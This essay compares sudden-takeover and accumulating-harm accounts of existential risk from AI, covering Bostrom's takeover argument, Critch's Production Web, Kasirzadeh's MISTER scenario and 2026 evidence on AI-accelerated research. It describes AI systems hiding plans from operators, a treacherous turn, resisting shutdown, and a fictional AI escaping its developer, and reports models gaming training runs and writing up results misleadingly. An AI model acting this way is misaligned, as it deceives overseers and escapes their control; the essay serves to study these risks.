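# Sudden Takeover or Accumulating Harm: Two Accounts of Existential Risk from AI

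## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and the two accounts of how AI could cause one

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently leaves humanity with only a small part of the future it could have had. Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. In the older account, an AI system far more capable than any person gains enough power to take over the world, and humans die out or permanently lose control of their future. In newer accounts, catastrophe can happen without a takeover. In one, disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms from many AI systems weaken society until one more shock causes it to collapse. In another, companies and governments hand their work to AI systems because their rivals do, until people have little influence left.

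Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the older account its most systematic form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had put forward many of the ideas earlier and more informally. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the account in which smaller harms add up. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who once worked at MIRI, has written about the economic route, in which competition causes the harm.

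### Extinction, collapse and recovery

The term "existential risk" goes back to 2002, when Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, used it for any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" what that life could become. Toby Ord credits Bostrom with the term in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. Bostrom's 2013 definition, quoted by Kasirzadeh (2024) in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly covers both "premature extinction" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a good future. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, writes more simply of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Potential here means everything people could still do and become, which Ord thinks is a great deal because the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

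Both definitions allow for outcomes in which people survive. In an essay for the United Nations' 2020 *Human Development Report*, Ord sorted existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Collapse means a world without civilisation. In a dystopia, civilisation continues in a terrible form with no way out.

Three cases show which disasters count as existential catastrophes. In the first, everybody dies. In the second, a war or a plague kills most of the world's population and brings down every government, but the survivors' descendants rebuild over the next few centuries. The third starts the same way and kills as many people, but the disaster also ruins the environment so badly that nobody can ever rebuild. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described an outcome like this, in which humans live as foragers from then on.

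Extinction and the collapse without recovery are existential catastrophes because nobody can undo the damage. The collapse with recovery is not one, although it kills just as many people. Real disasters haven't been existential catastrophes either. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population, by the figures in Ord's essay for the United Nations, and Europe recovered. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", though he added that the word didn't mean acceptable. His examples include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade.

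An existential catastrophe may kill hardly anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which the economy booms and people live no worse than they do now, but AI systems make nearly all the decisions that matter and humans can't take them back. They count this as an enormous loss of human potential. Ord's definition depends on how much of the future humanity has lost, so a comfortable life for people without power doesn't rule out a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. A permanent loss doesn't qualify unless it also destroys much of humanity's potential, which the extinction of the dodo did not.

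### When is a collapse permanent?

A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible, according to the entry on the subject at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A global collapse that people recover from is only a "global catastrophe". Ord reports in his United Nations essay that researchers who study nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, think it might cause civilisation to collapse but would be very unlikely to kill everyone directly. So whether nuclear war is an existential risk depends largely on whether the survivors could rebuild.

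Kasirzadeh considers the same question about AI, as an objection to her own view. The objection is that no past collapse has ended humanity or permanently ended civilisation. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past society, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly spread to the rest, as COVID-19 did.

This reply seems to cover only half of what she needs. Tight connections make it more likely that a collapse would be global, but they don't explain why people couldn't recover from it, and COVID-19 is an awkward example because the world economy recovered. A global collapse is unrecoverable only if something blocks the rebuilding. Ord's foragers face a ruined environment. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions extreme climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. An account of AI-driven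 collapse needs a similar obstacle, or a reason to think the failing institutions would never re-form.

Another difficulty is that nobody can be certain at the time that a loss will be permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to take over the world and looks set to last forever. People living through the takeover would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if the regime fell after eighty years and the definition depended on how much value humanity actually lost. Greaves therefore considers defining the catastrophe by the loss of *expected* value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A takeover that will very probably last would then count as a catastrophe when it happens, even if the regime later falls.

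The choice between these definitions matters more for slow harms than for sudden ones. Suppose a long series of minor disruptions ends in permanent ruin. If we go by actual losses, any disruption that helped cause the ruin looks like an existential catastrophe, however trivial it was. In a deliberately silly example from Greaves, someone helps a stranger across the road and by chance sets off a totalitarian takeover a century later. Going by expected value avoids this problem, because helping the stranger hardly changes what anyone should expect of the future. Neither does a single disinformation campaign, though a thousand might if they leave a society unable to agree on basic facts.

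### Whose future counts

Bostrom's definitions concern intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord's concerns humanity. This difference rarely matters for asteroids, but it matters for AI because an AI system that replaced us might also be intelligent and come from Earth. Greaves accepts that such a replacement needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have what made humans valuable, which on her account means sentience as well as intelligence. Kasirzadeh chooses "humanity" for practical reasons. Most of the debate about AI is about what happens to people, and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they aim to benefit humanity.

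Philosophers also disagree about how bad extinction would be. If the value of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, extinction is enormously bad because it removes nearly all of that total. Greaves notes that this conclusion is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which judge how bad an outcome is by how bad it is for particular people, and that some views that prioritize reducing suffering may not support it either. Someone who holds one of these views can still regard permanent global tyranny as one of the worst possible disasters, and would still find a concept that covers more than extinction useful.

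### How two fields grew apart

When people at large AI companies and universities began to argue publicly about AI's dangers, they were often talking about different things. One group studied harms that AI systems already caused or soon would, usually called social or ethical risks, such as racial bias in healthcare software, leaks of personal data, mass surveillance and job losses. The other group studied how a future AI system might end human civilisation. Kasirzadeh says the two kinds of risk are usually separated by scope and severity, with limited, recoverable harms on one side and irreversible ones on the other.

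The division was sometimes sharp. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak openly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh recounts a CNN interview from that year in which Hinton contrasted his worries with those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and said that hers were not "existentially serious". On the other side, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

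Kasirzadeh offers two tentative explanations for the gap. The first is that people who worried about extinction mostly had in mind an *agent*, a system that chooses actions in an environment to achieve a goal, whereas research on social harms covered any software that made decisions about people or influenced them. The second is that Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky often subscribe to effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly to what we should do now) or the rationalist movement, and some researchers on social harms find those views irrelevant or objectionable.

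Ord also remarked, in his interview with Fitch, that people tend to divide existential risks into silos. They count someone who studies asteroids or AI as an existential risk researcher, but not someone who works on wider social problems. While writing his book, he came to think this was a mistake because of what he calls *risk factors*, conditions that may not destroy humanity's potential themselves but make it more likely that something will. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. He also mentions mass unemployment from AI, which could push desperate governments into radical policies.

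So at least one leading writer on existential risk had connected the two kinds of problem by 2020, but his connection is weaker than Kasirzadeh's. For Ord, unemployment makes the world worse at dealing with some other danger, such as an engineered pandemic, whereas Kasirzadeh thinks that enough social harms in combination could themselves bring down civilisation. If she is right, even someone who cares only about extinction and permanent collapse can't treat disinformation or surveillance as someone else's problem.

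### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh's paper, released as a preprint in January 2024 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, defines two hypotheses. According to the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risks from superintelligence involve "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to extinction or "cause an unrecoverable decline" in humanity's potential. According to the *accumulative* hypothesis, existential risks from AI come from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". These disruptions weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

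*Resilience* is the capacity of a society or system to absorb a shock and recover from it. A country with working hospitals, spare power stations and a public that believes official warnings can get through a severe cyberattack. The same attack might be ruinous if all of these had decayed over the previous ten years. The trigger in Kasirzadeh's definition can therefore be fairly modest, because the catastrophe results mostly from the earlier damage.

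*Superintelligence* appears only in the decisive hypothesis. It means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that beats everyone only at chess or protein folding doesn't qualify. The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require AI this capable, but it doesn't rule out more advanced systems either.

The two definitions also differ slightly in the outcomes they cover. An "unrecoverable decline" in potential could be a dystopia or a collapse, while the accumulative hypothesis, as Kasirzadeh words it, always ends in collapse. The future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with a thriving economy and powerless humans, is gradual and permanent but needn't involve any collapse. Read strictly, it falls outside both hypotheses, but it clearly belongs with the slower routes, and a full comparison has to include it.

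"Decisive" is Kasirzadeh's own label for the view she finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom does write of a "decisive strategic advantage", but he means a lead large enough to dominate the world. Kasirzadeh treats Bostrom as the view's main representative, credits Yudkowsky with starting the discussion after 2000, and cites a remark of Ord's about catastrophes in support. She claims that the decisive view has been dominant, but says that not everyone who writes about existential risk holds it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that the field has concentrated on deliberate misuse and on AI systems that act abruptly to seize power. Both papers introduce an alternative, so they may simplify the earlier work they describe.

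The distinction has since appeared in other debates. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to criticise the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who estimate the danger from AI by considering how humanity might survive it. Vredenburgh thinks their model would have to be more complicated to include other mechanisms by which an existential threat might arise.

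### Takeoff, and one power or several

It's easy to confuse how quickly AI improves with how quickly a catastrophe happens. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take days if it is fast or decades if it is slow. In the decisive hypothesis, "abrupt" describes the catastrophe, not the takeoff. AI could improve slowly for thirty years, and a system could then seize power in a week.

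The other pair of terms concerns how many powers there are. A scenario is *unipolar* if one AI system, or one state or company that controls such a system, dominates everyone else, and *multipolar* if there are several powers and none can impose its will on the rest. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), another reply to Cappelen and his co-authors, uses "multipolar" for worlds with many superhumanly intelligent AI systems, and argues that their method may overestimate the danger because it partly neglects ways for humanity to survive in such worlds.

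Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried most about unipolar outcomes, and Critch's work is largely about multipolar ones. But a multipolar catastrophe could also be sudden, since two states with superintelligent weapons could destroy each other and everyone else within hours.

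## How a single AI system could gain decisive power

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the standard takeover argument. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and its lead over its rivals grows until it could dominate the world. It then takes over, and nobody else has the power to reverse what it does. Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A system might improve itself for a while and then stall, or a company might have a huge lead and still be unable to defeat an army.

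### How self-improvement could speed up

The argument starts with I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes this passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and adds that many people have since questioned Good's certainty.

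Bostrom wrote the matter as a ratio:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. When it is high, a lot of effort produces little progress.

Self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the pace also depends on recalcitrance. Suppose an AI system does all the work of improving itself, so that doubling its intelligence also doubles the optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays the same, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, because the easy ideas have run out, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If recalcitrance halves each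 time, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After a first doubling of one year, the formula then fits infinitely many more into the second year, so in practice something outside the formula, such as the supply of chips, would set the limit.

Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

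### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky treats the same problem as one of investment. An AI system can put some of its cognitive work into better algorithms or faster computers, which then do more cognitive work. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom emits neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

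The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose that one unit of improvement lets a system find *k* further units, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 units when *k* is 0.5 and 10 units when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. When *k* is near 1, a system that is only slightly better at AI research could therefore improve far more. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence well enough to calculate *k* as Fermi could for uranium.

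The speed of growth depends on delays as well as on *k*. In Fermi's pile, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. Without them, at the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the equivalent of a late neutron is an improvement that has to wait for something in the outside world, such as a new chip factory. A system that improves by rewriting its own software doesn't have this delay.

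Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each gain requires exponentially more computing power, and millions of AIs as capable as John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one would. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up economic growth, but no single system contributes more than a tiny share of the progress. In the "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. Yudkowsky takes the explosion seriously mainly because an AI system could reinvest its gains in its own intelligence, which people have never been able to do with their brains. Farming and science made humanity richer, but nobody could use that wealth to speed up their neurons.

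He denies that he is arguing by analogy, and he says AI is the harder case because, unlike the uranium in a reactor, an AI might try to undo the controls placed on it.

### From a head start to a singleton

If several AI systems went through an intelligence explosion at the same time, no single system would gain decisive power. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and takeoff lasts two weeks, the company finishes more than five months before the rival starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two overlap for nine and a half years, which gives the rival time to hire away staff or steal code and gives governments time to step in. Bostrom therefore expected a fast takeoff to produce a single winner and a slow one to produce several competitors, and thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

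The winner needs what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for complete world domination, which is a very high bar. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of his chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), one suggestion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become some 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal everyone else's. Another participant objected that the team wouldn't need half the economy if it could gain control of enough armies.

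The same discussion turned to Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Sceptics pointed out that the two men owed much of their success to disease and local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress, answered that an AI system could find local allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the system advising one of them behind the scenes. This picture seems more plausible to me, and it means that the system's own share of the world's resources is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

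An actor with a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. The United States briefly had the only atomic bombs and didn't try to conquer the world with them, though it's doubtful that it could have. A participant in the discussion, drawing on Bostrom, argued that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction, but that an AI system indifferent to risk might accept it.

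If a single AI system gained decisive power, the result would be a *singleton*, a world order with one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. A singleton needn't be an AI system or do harm. A democratic world government would be one, and so would a system that intervened only to prevent catastrophes. But no rival would be strong enough to stop a singleton with bad goals, which is why, on the takeover account, the loss would be permanent.

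### Why a powerful system might take over

Bostrom's explanation of why an AI system would want to rule people begins with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and still care only about making paperclips. The thesis implies that high intelligence wouldn't automatically make a system good, but it doesn't show that developers will build a system with bad goals.

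*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals call for many of the same means. A system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving theorems will both do better with more computers, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off or changes its goal. Taking power from humans could therefore be useful even to a system that has no hostility towards them. This applies less strongly to some systems, such as one with a small task and a one-hour deadline, which would gain little from taking power.

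A system with such reasons would do better to hide them at first. In a *treacherous turn*, it cooperates while weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example with invented numbers. A system has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so its best plan is to behave well for a year. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of safety, because a safe system and a patient, dangerous one would behave alike.

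### The argument over gradual progress

The longest-running objection is that AI will improve too gradually for one system to leave everyone behind. Robin Hanson, an economist, debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008 and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and no single inventor took over the world. (Gradual doesn't mean gentle here. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper cites a prediction of Hanson's that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year.)

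Christiano later turned the objection into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows by just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. He reasons that people can usually build a slightly worse version of any invention slightly earlier, so a system that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it. Under this forecast, governments would have time to react, and the leader's rivals would have systems nearly as good. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

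Yudkowsky replied with the example of chimpanzees. Human brains have roughly four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, a step about as big as the one from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, yet only the human step led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would adopt such improvements as they appeared. I think Christiano's argument is stronger. The chimpanzee example shows that a sudden jump can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often one happens when engineers are searching for it.

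Yudkowsky also replies that smooth progress can have sudden effects. A system that could hide only 95% of a plot from its operators would have good reason to wait, but a slightly better system might hide all of it and so have good reason to act. Economic statistics might show nothing unusual beforehand, partly because regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years. They couldn't block an attack in the same way. If this is right, people could get little warning even if Christiano is correct that progress will be smooth.

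Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that gradual progress wouldn't rule out a single winner. He was answering people who thought that close rivals would form coalitions to hold back the leader. While working on a reply to critics, he realised that the original argument "made a big mistake", and he added a note to the essay saying so. The 2019 argument therefore can't support his conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

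An AI system could also destroy humanity without ever being able to rule the world. For example, it might launch an attack that kills everyone but also wrecks the power stations and computers it runs on. By Bostrom's definition, such a system would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it couldn't have dominated the world afterwards. Destroying humanity is easier than taking control of the world, so a sudden catastrophe doesn't require the full chain from self-improvement to singleton.

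### Does the argument still need a fast takeoff?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems by training and can't precisely choose the goals the systems end up with. A superintelligence would therefore probably have goals that leave no room for people, and it would win any conflict with them. None of these claims requires an intelligence explosion. In the book's illustrative story, an AI system called Sable escapes from its developer, gathers money and human helpers in secret, and releases a deadly disease before it becomes a superintelligence.

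The book's argument depends on a point of no return. Engineers can test a safety method on systems too weak to kill everyone, but they can't learn from its failure on the first system that is strong enough. Such a point exists however slowly AI approaches it. A slow approach still helps because it gives researchers more weak systems to learn from, and people who are more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares usually expect those lessons to carry over to stronger systems. The 2025 argument therefore requires one or more systems that humanity couldn't defeat, but not a fast takeoff.

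### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence about the first step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Over eleven weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

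These numbers are rough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up.

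AI performed less impressively in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then wrote up the results misleadingly.

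Newer models that probably had seen the human method did better but still couldn't match it, which suggests that they also find it hard to carry out a good idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes open-ended research from tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI agents now make progress.

The two findings are compatible because METR measured how fast people and AI systems improve models together, while Epoch measured what AI systems could invent alone. A company can double its pace by having AI write its code and run its experiments while people still choose what to try. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs of such contributions. Despite the poor results, Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally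 fast".

We can't infer the value of *k* from a doubled pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two predictions that people often conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating, even with a fixed supply of computing power, until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first and moderately support the second. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, which is the point in dispute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, in an essay reposted on the EA Forum, argue that both sides rely on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to get more data.

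### How large are the leads?

If takeoff has to be shorter than the leader's head start, the size of today's head starts matters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with closed models, which companies sell access to but don't release. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best downloadable American model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured instead by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

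One company's lead over its closest competitor, which neither figure measures, looks smaller. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index come from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company pulling far ahead might well keep its best system private.

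A lead of about three months would be plenty in a takeoff that lasts days, but in one that lasts several years, the follower would go through nearly all of it alongside the leader. The same lead can also matter more if progress speeds up. By Mozilla's figures, closed models double the length of the tasks they can handle every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months lets them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time halved and the lead stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. The lead might shrink, though, because followers can use AI to speed up their own research and can copy what the leader has already shown to work.

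## How smaller harms and competition could add up to catastrophe

A takeover needs one AI system that nobody can defeat. In the slower routes to catastrophe, many weaker systems do as much damage. Kasirzadeh argues that their harms add up until society can't withstand another shock. Critch argues that competition between companies pushes people out of the economy, even while most people get richer.

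### How one failure spreads to the next

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, a method for studying how the parts of a large system affect one another. Researchers have also used it to study financial crises and climate tipping points. In this account, a catastrophe starts with a disturbance, which can be as small as a software bug or a mistaken trade. The disturbance then spreads along the links between systems, as when one power station fails and its neighbours can't carry the extra load. Its effects may grow as it spreads, because one AI system can build on another's faulty output and make the error worse, or because the consequences can aggravate the original problem. Past some threshold, a little more pressure changes the whole system abruptly, which Kasirzadeh compares to a glass shattering.

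She applies the method to economic, political and military systems. Automation may enrich AI's owners while other people lose their jobs. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance and so weaken its democratic institutions. Military uses of AI strain relations between countries and influence which technologies those countries fund. Trouble in any of these systems can spread to the others.

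Her main illustration is "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, but civilisation survives all of this.

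Then a coordinated, AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as well. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

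A blackout across three continents would be a disaster at any time, so this trigger is surprisingly large for a theory in which a modest one could be enough. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the earlier decline. A better test would compare this scenario with the same attack on a healthy society.

Kasirzadeh names three differences between this pathway and a takeover:

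- **Source.** A takeover starts with one superintelligence. Accumulating harms come from many AI systems, each of which does limited damage.
- **Spread.** A superintelligence could reach nearly every part of society. Ordinary AI systems affect particular areas, and the damage travels only where those areas are connected.
- **Development.** A superintelligence that gains computing power gets better at gaining more, so things get worse quickly and in one direction. Accumulating harms allow partial recoveries, and Kasirzadeh draws them as a zigzag line.

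### Can damage outpace repair?

Whether accumulating harms end in collapse depends on how quickly people repair the damage. In an invented example, a society's resilience starts at 100 points, AI-driven harms remove 6 points a year, and repairs restore 4, for a net loss of 2 points a year. The society would survive a 60-point shock in year 10, when it has 80 points left, but not in year 25, when it has 50. If repairs restored 6 points a year, resilience would stay at 100 and the society would survive that shock in any year.

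This version only adds harms together. Kasirzadeh also thinks that damage reduces a society's ability to correct itself. If repairs instead restore 4% of the remaining resilience each year, they still add 4 points in the first year, but they add less as the society weakens. After *t* years, resilience is 150 − 50 × 1.04^*t*, which falls below 60 in year 15.

Damage can also make people work harder at repair. After a wave of fraud, banks buy better security and parliaments pass new laws. Suppose repairs restore 4 points a year plus a tenth of all the points lost so far. Resilience then sinks towards 80 and levels off, because at that level repairs restore as much as the harms remove. The society could survive the shock in any year.

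| How repair responds to damage | Resilience in year 10 | Resilience in year 25 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 80 | 50 | Runs out in year 50 |
| Weakens | 76 | 17 | Runs out in about year 28 |
| Strengthens | 87 | 81 | Levels off at 80 |

The most worrying harms are therefore those that make damage harder to repair. A government that people trust can respond to job losses with better benefits. Disinformation could do more lasting damage if it leaves people unwilling to believe officials who are trying to help.

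Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI's harms to that of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide accumulates because much of it stays in the air for centuries, whereas the effects of a deepfake scandal may fade in months. This difference helps show that AI's harms will accumulate only if their effects last, or if new harms arrive faster than people recover from the old ones.

### Permanence and prediction

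Even if resilience ran out, the collapse might not be permanent. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection by citing tight connections, which could leave no unharmed region to help the others rebuild. But a lack of outside help would slow recovery, not necessarily prevent it, and connections can also help, as when a country with spare electricity supplies its neighbour. The wars and engineered diseases in the 2040 scenario might prevent recovery, but then they would be what made the collapse permanent, and they could happen without decades of decline.

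Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. She replies that societies are complex, and that simple stories such as the paperclip maximiser leave out how they work. Researchers could monitor the disruptions and look for early signs that a threshold is near.

That is a good defence of the model's realism, but it doesn't make the model easier to use. Almost any history fits a line that drifts downwards with temporary recoveries. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to estimate how fast harms build up, how fast people repair them and where the threshold lies. Kasirzadeh's paper contains no simulations. She asks other researchers to build them using system dynamics and check them against historical data. System dynamics uses equations to describe how quantities such as trust and unemployment affect one another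 over time.

### Competition that nobody controls

Monitoring disruptions would help little if the economy kept booming while people lost control of it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes futures in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or AI system causing it.

A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead the way without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Economic competition can work the same way, because when one company refuses to automate, its rivals can take its customers.

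In Critch's main story, the "Production Web", technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and companies without it fall behind. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of the leading companies, and the workers receive generous severance pay. These companies mine, build and generate power for one another until they need nothing from anyone outside the network. They trade too quickly for banks to keep up, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators no paper trail.

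Meanwhile, people enjoy very cheap goods. This makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because antitrust law judges them largely by their effect on consumers. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories too much to shut them down, and the factories are too well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

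Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In a much faster version, automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more never goes away. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't be enough to prevent that ending.

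A reviewer commenting under Critch's essay questions whether competition is this ruthless. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. These factors might only delay the process, but that would give governments more time to act.

### Would the companies still serve their owners?

In the comments, Christiano asked a more basic question, which was why the companies would stop working for their shareholders. He argued that a company whose AI did what its owners wanted could automate everything, grow quickly and still pay them in the end. If oxygen ran short, the AI would try as hard to secure it for the owners as it had to secure electricity for the factories. Christiano concluded that the story depends on AI systems that don't do what their owners want, which is the familiar alignment problem.

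Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, a board of directors at first regularly checks the decisions of its automated chief executive. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, and it obeys. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the checks, but none wants to be the only one to keep them, and the boards never reach an agreement. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

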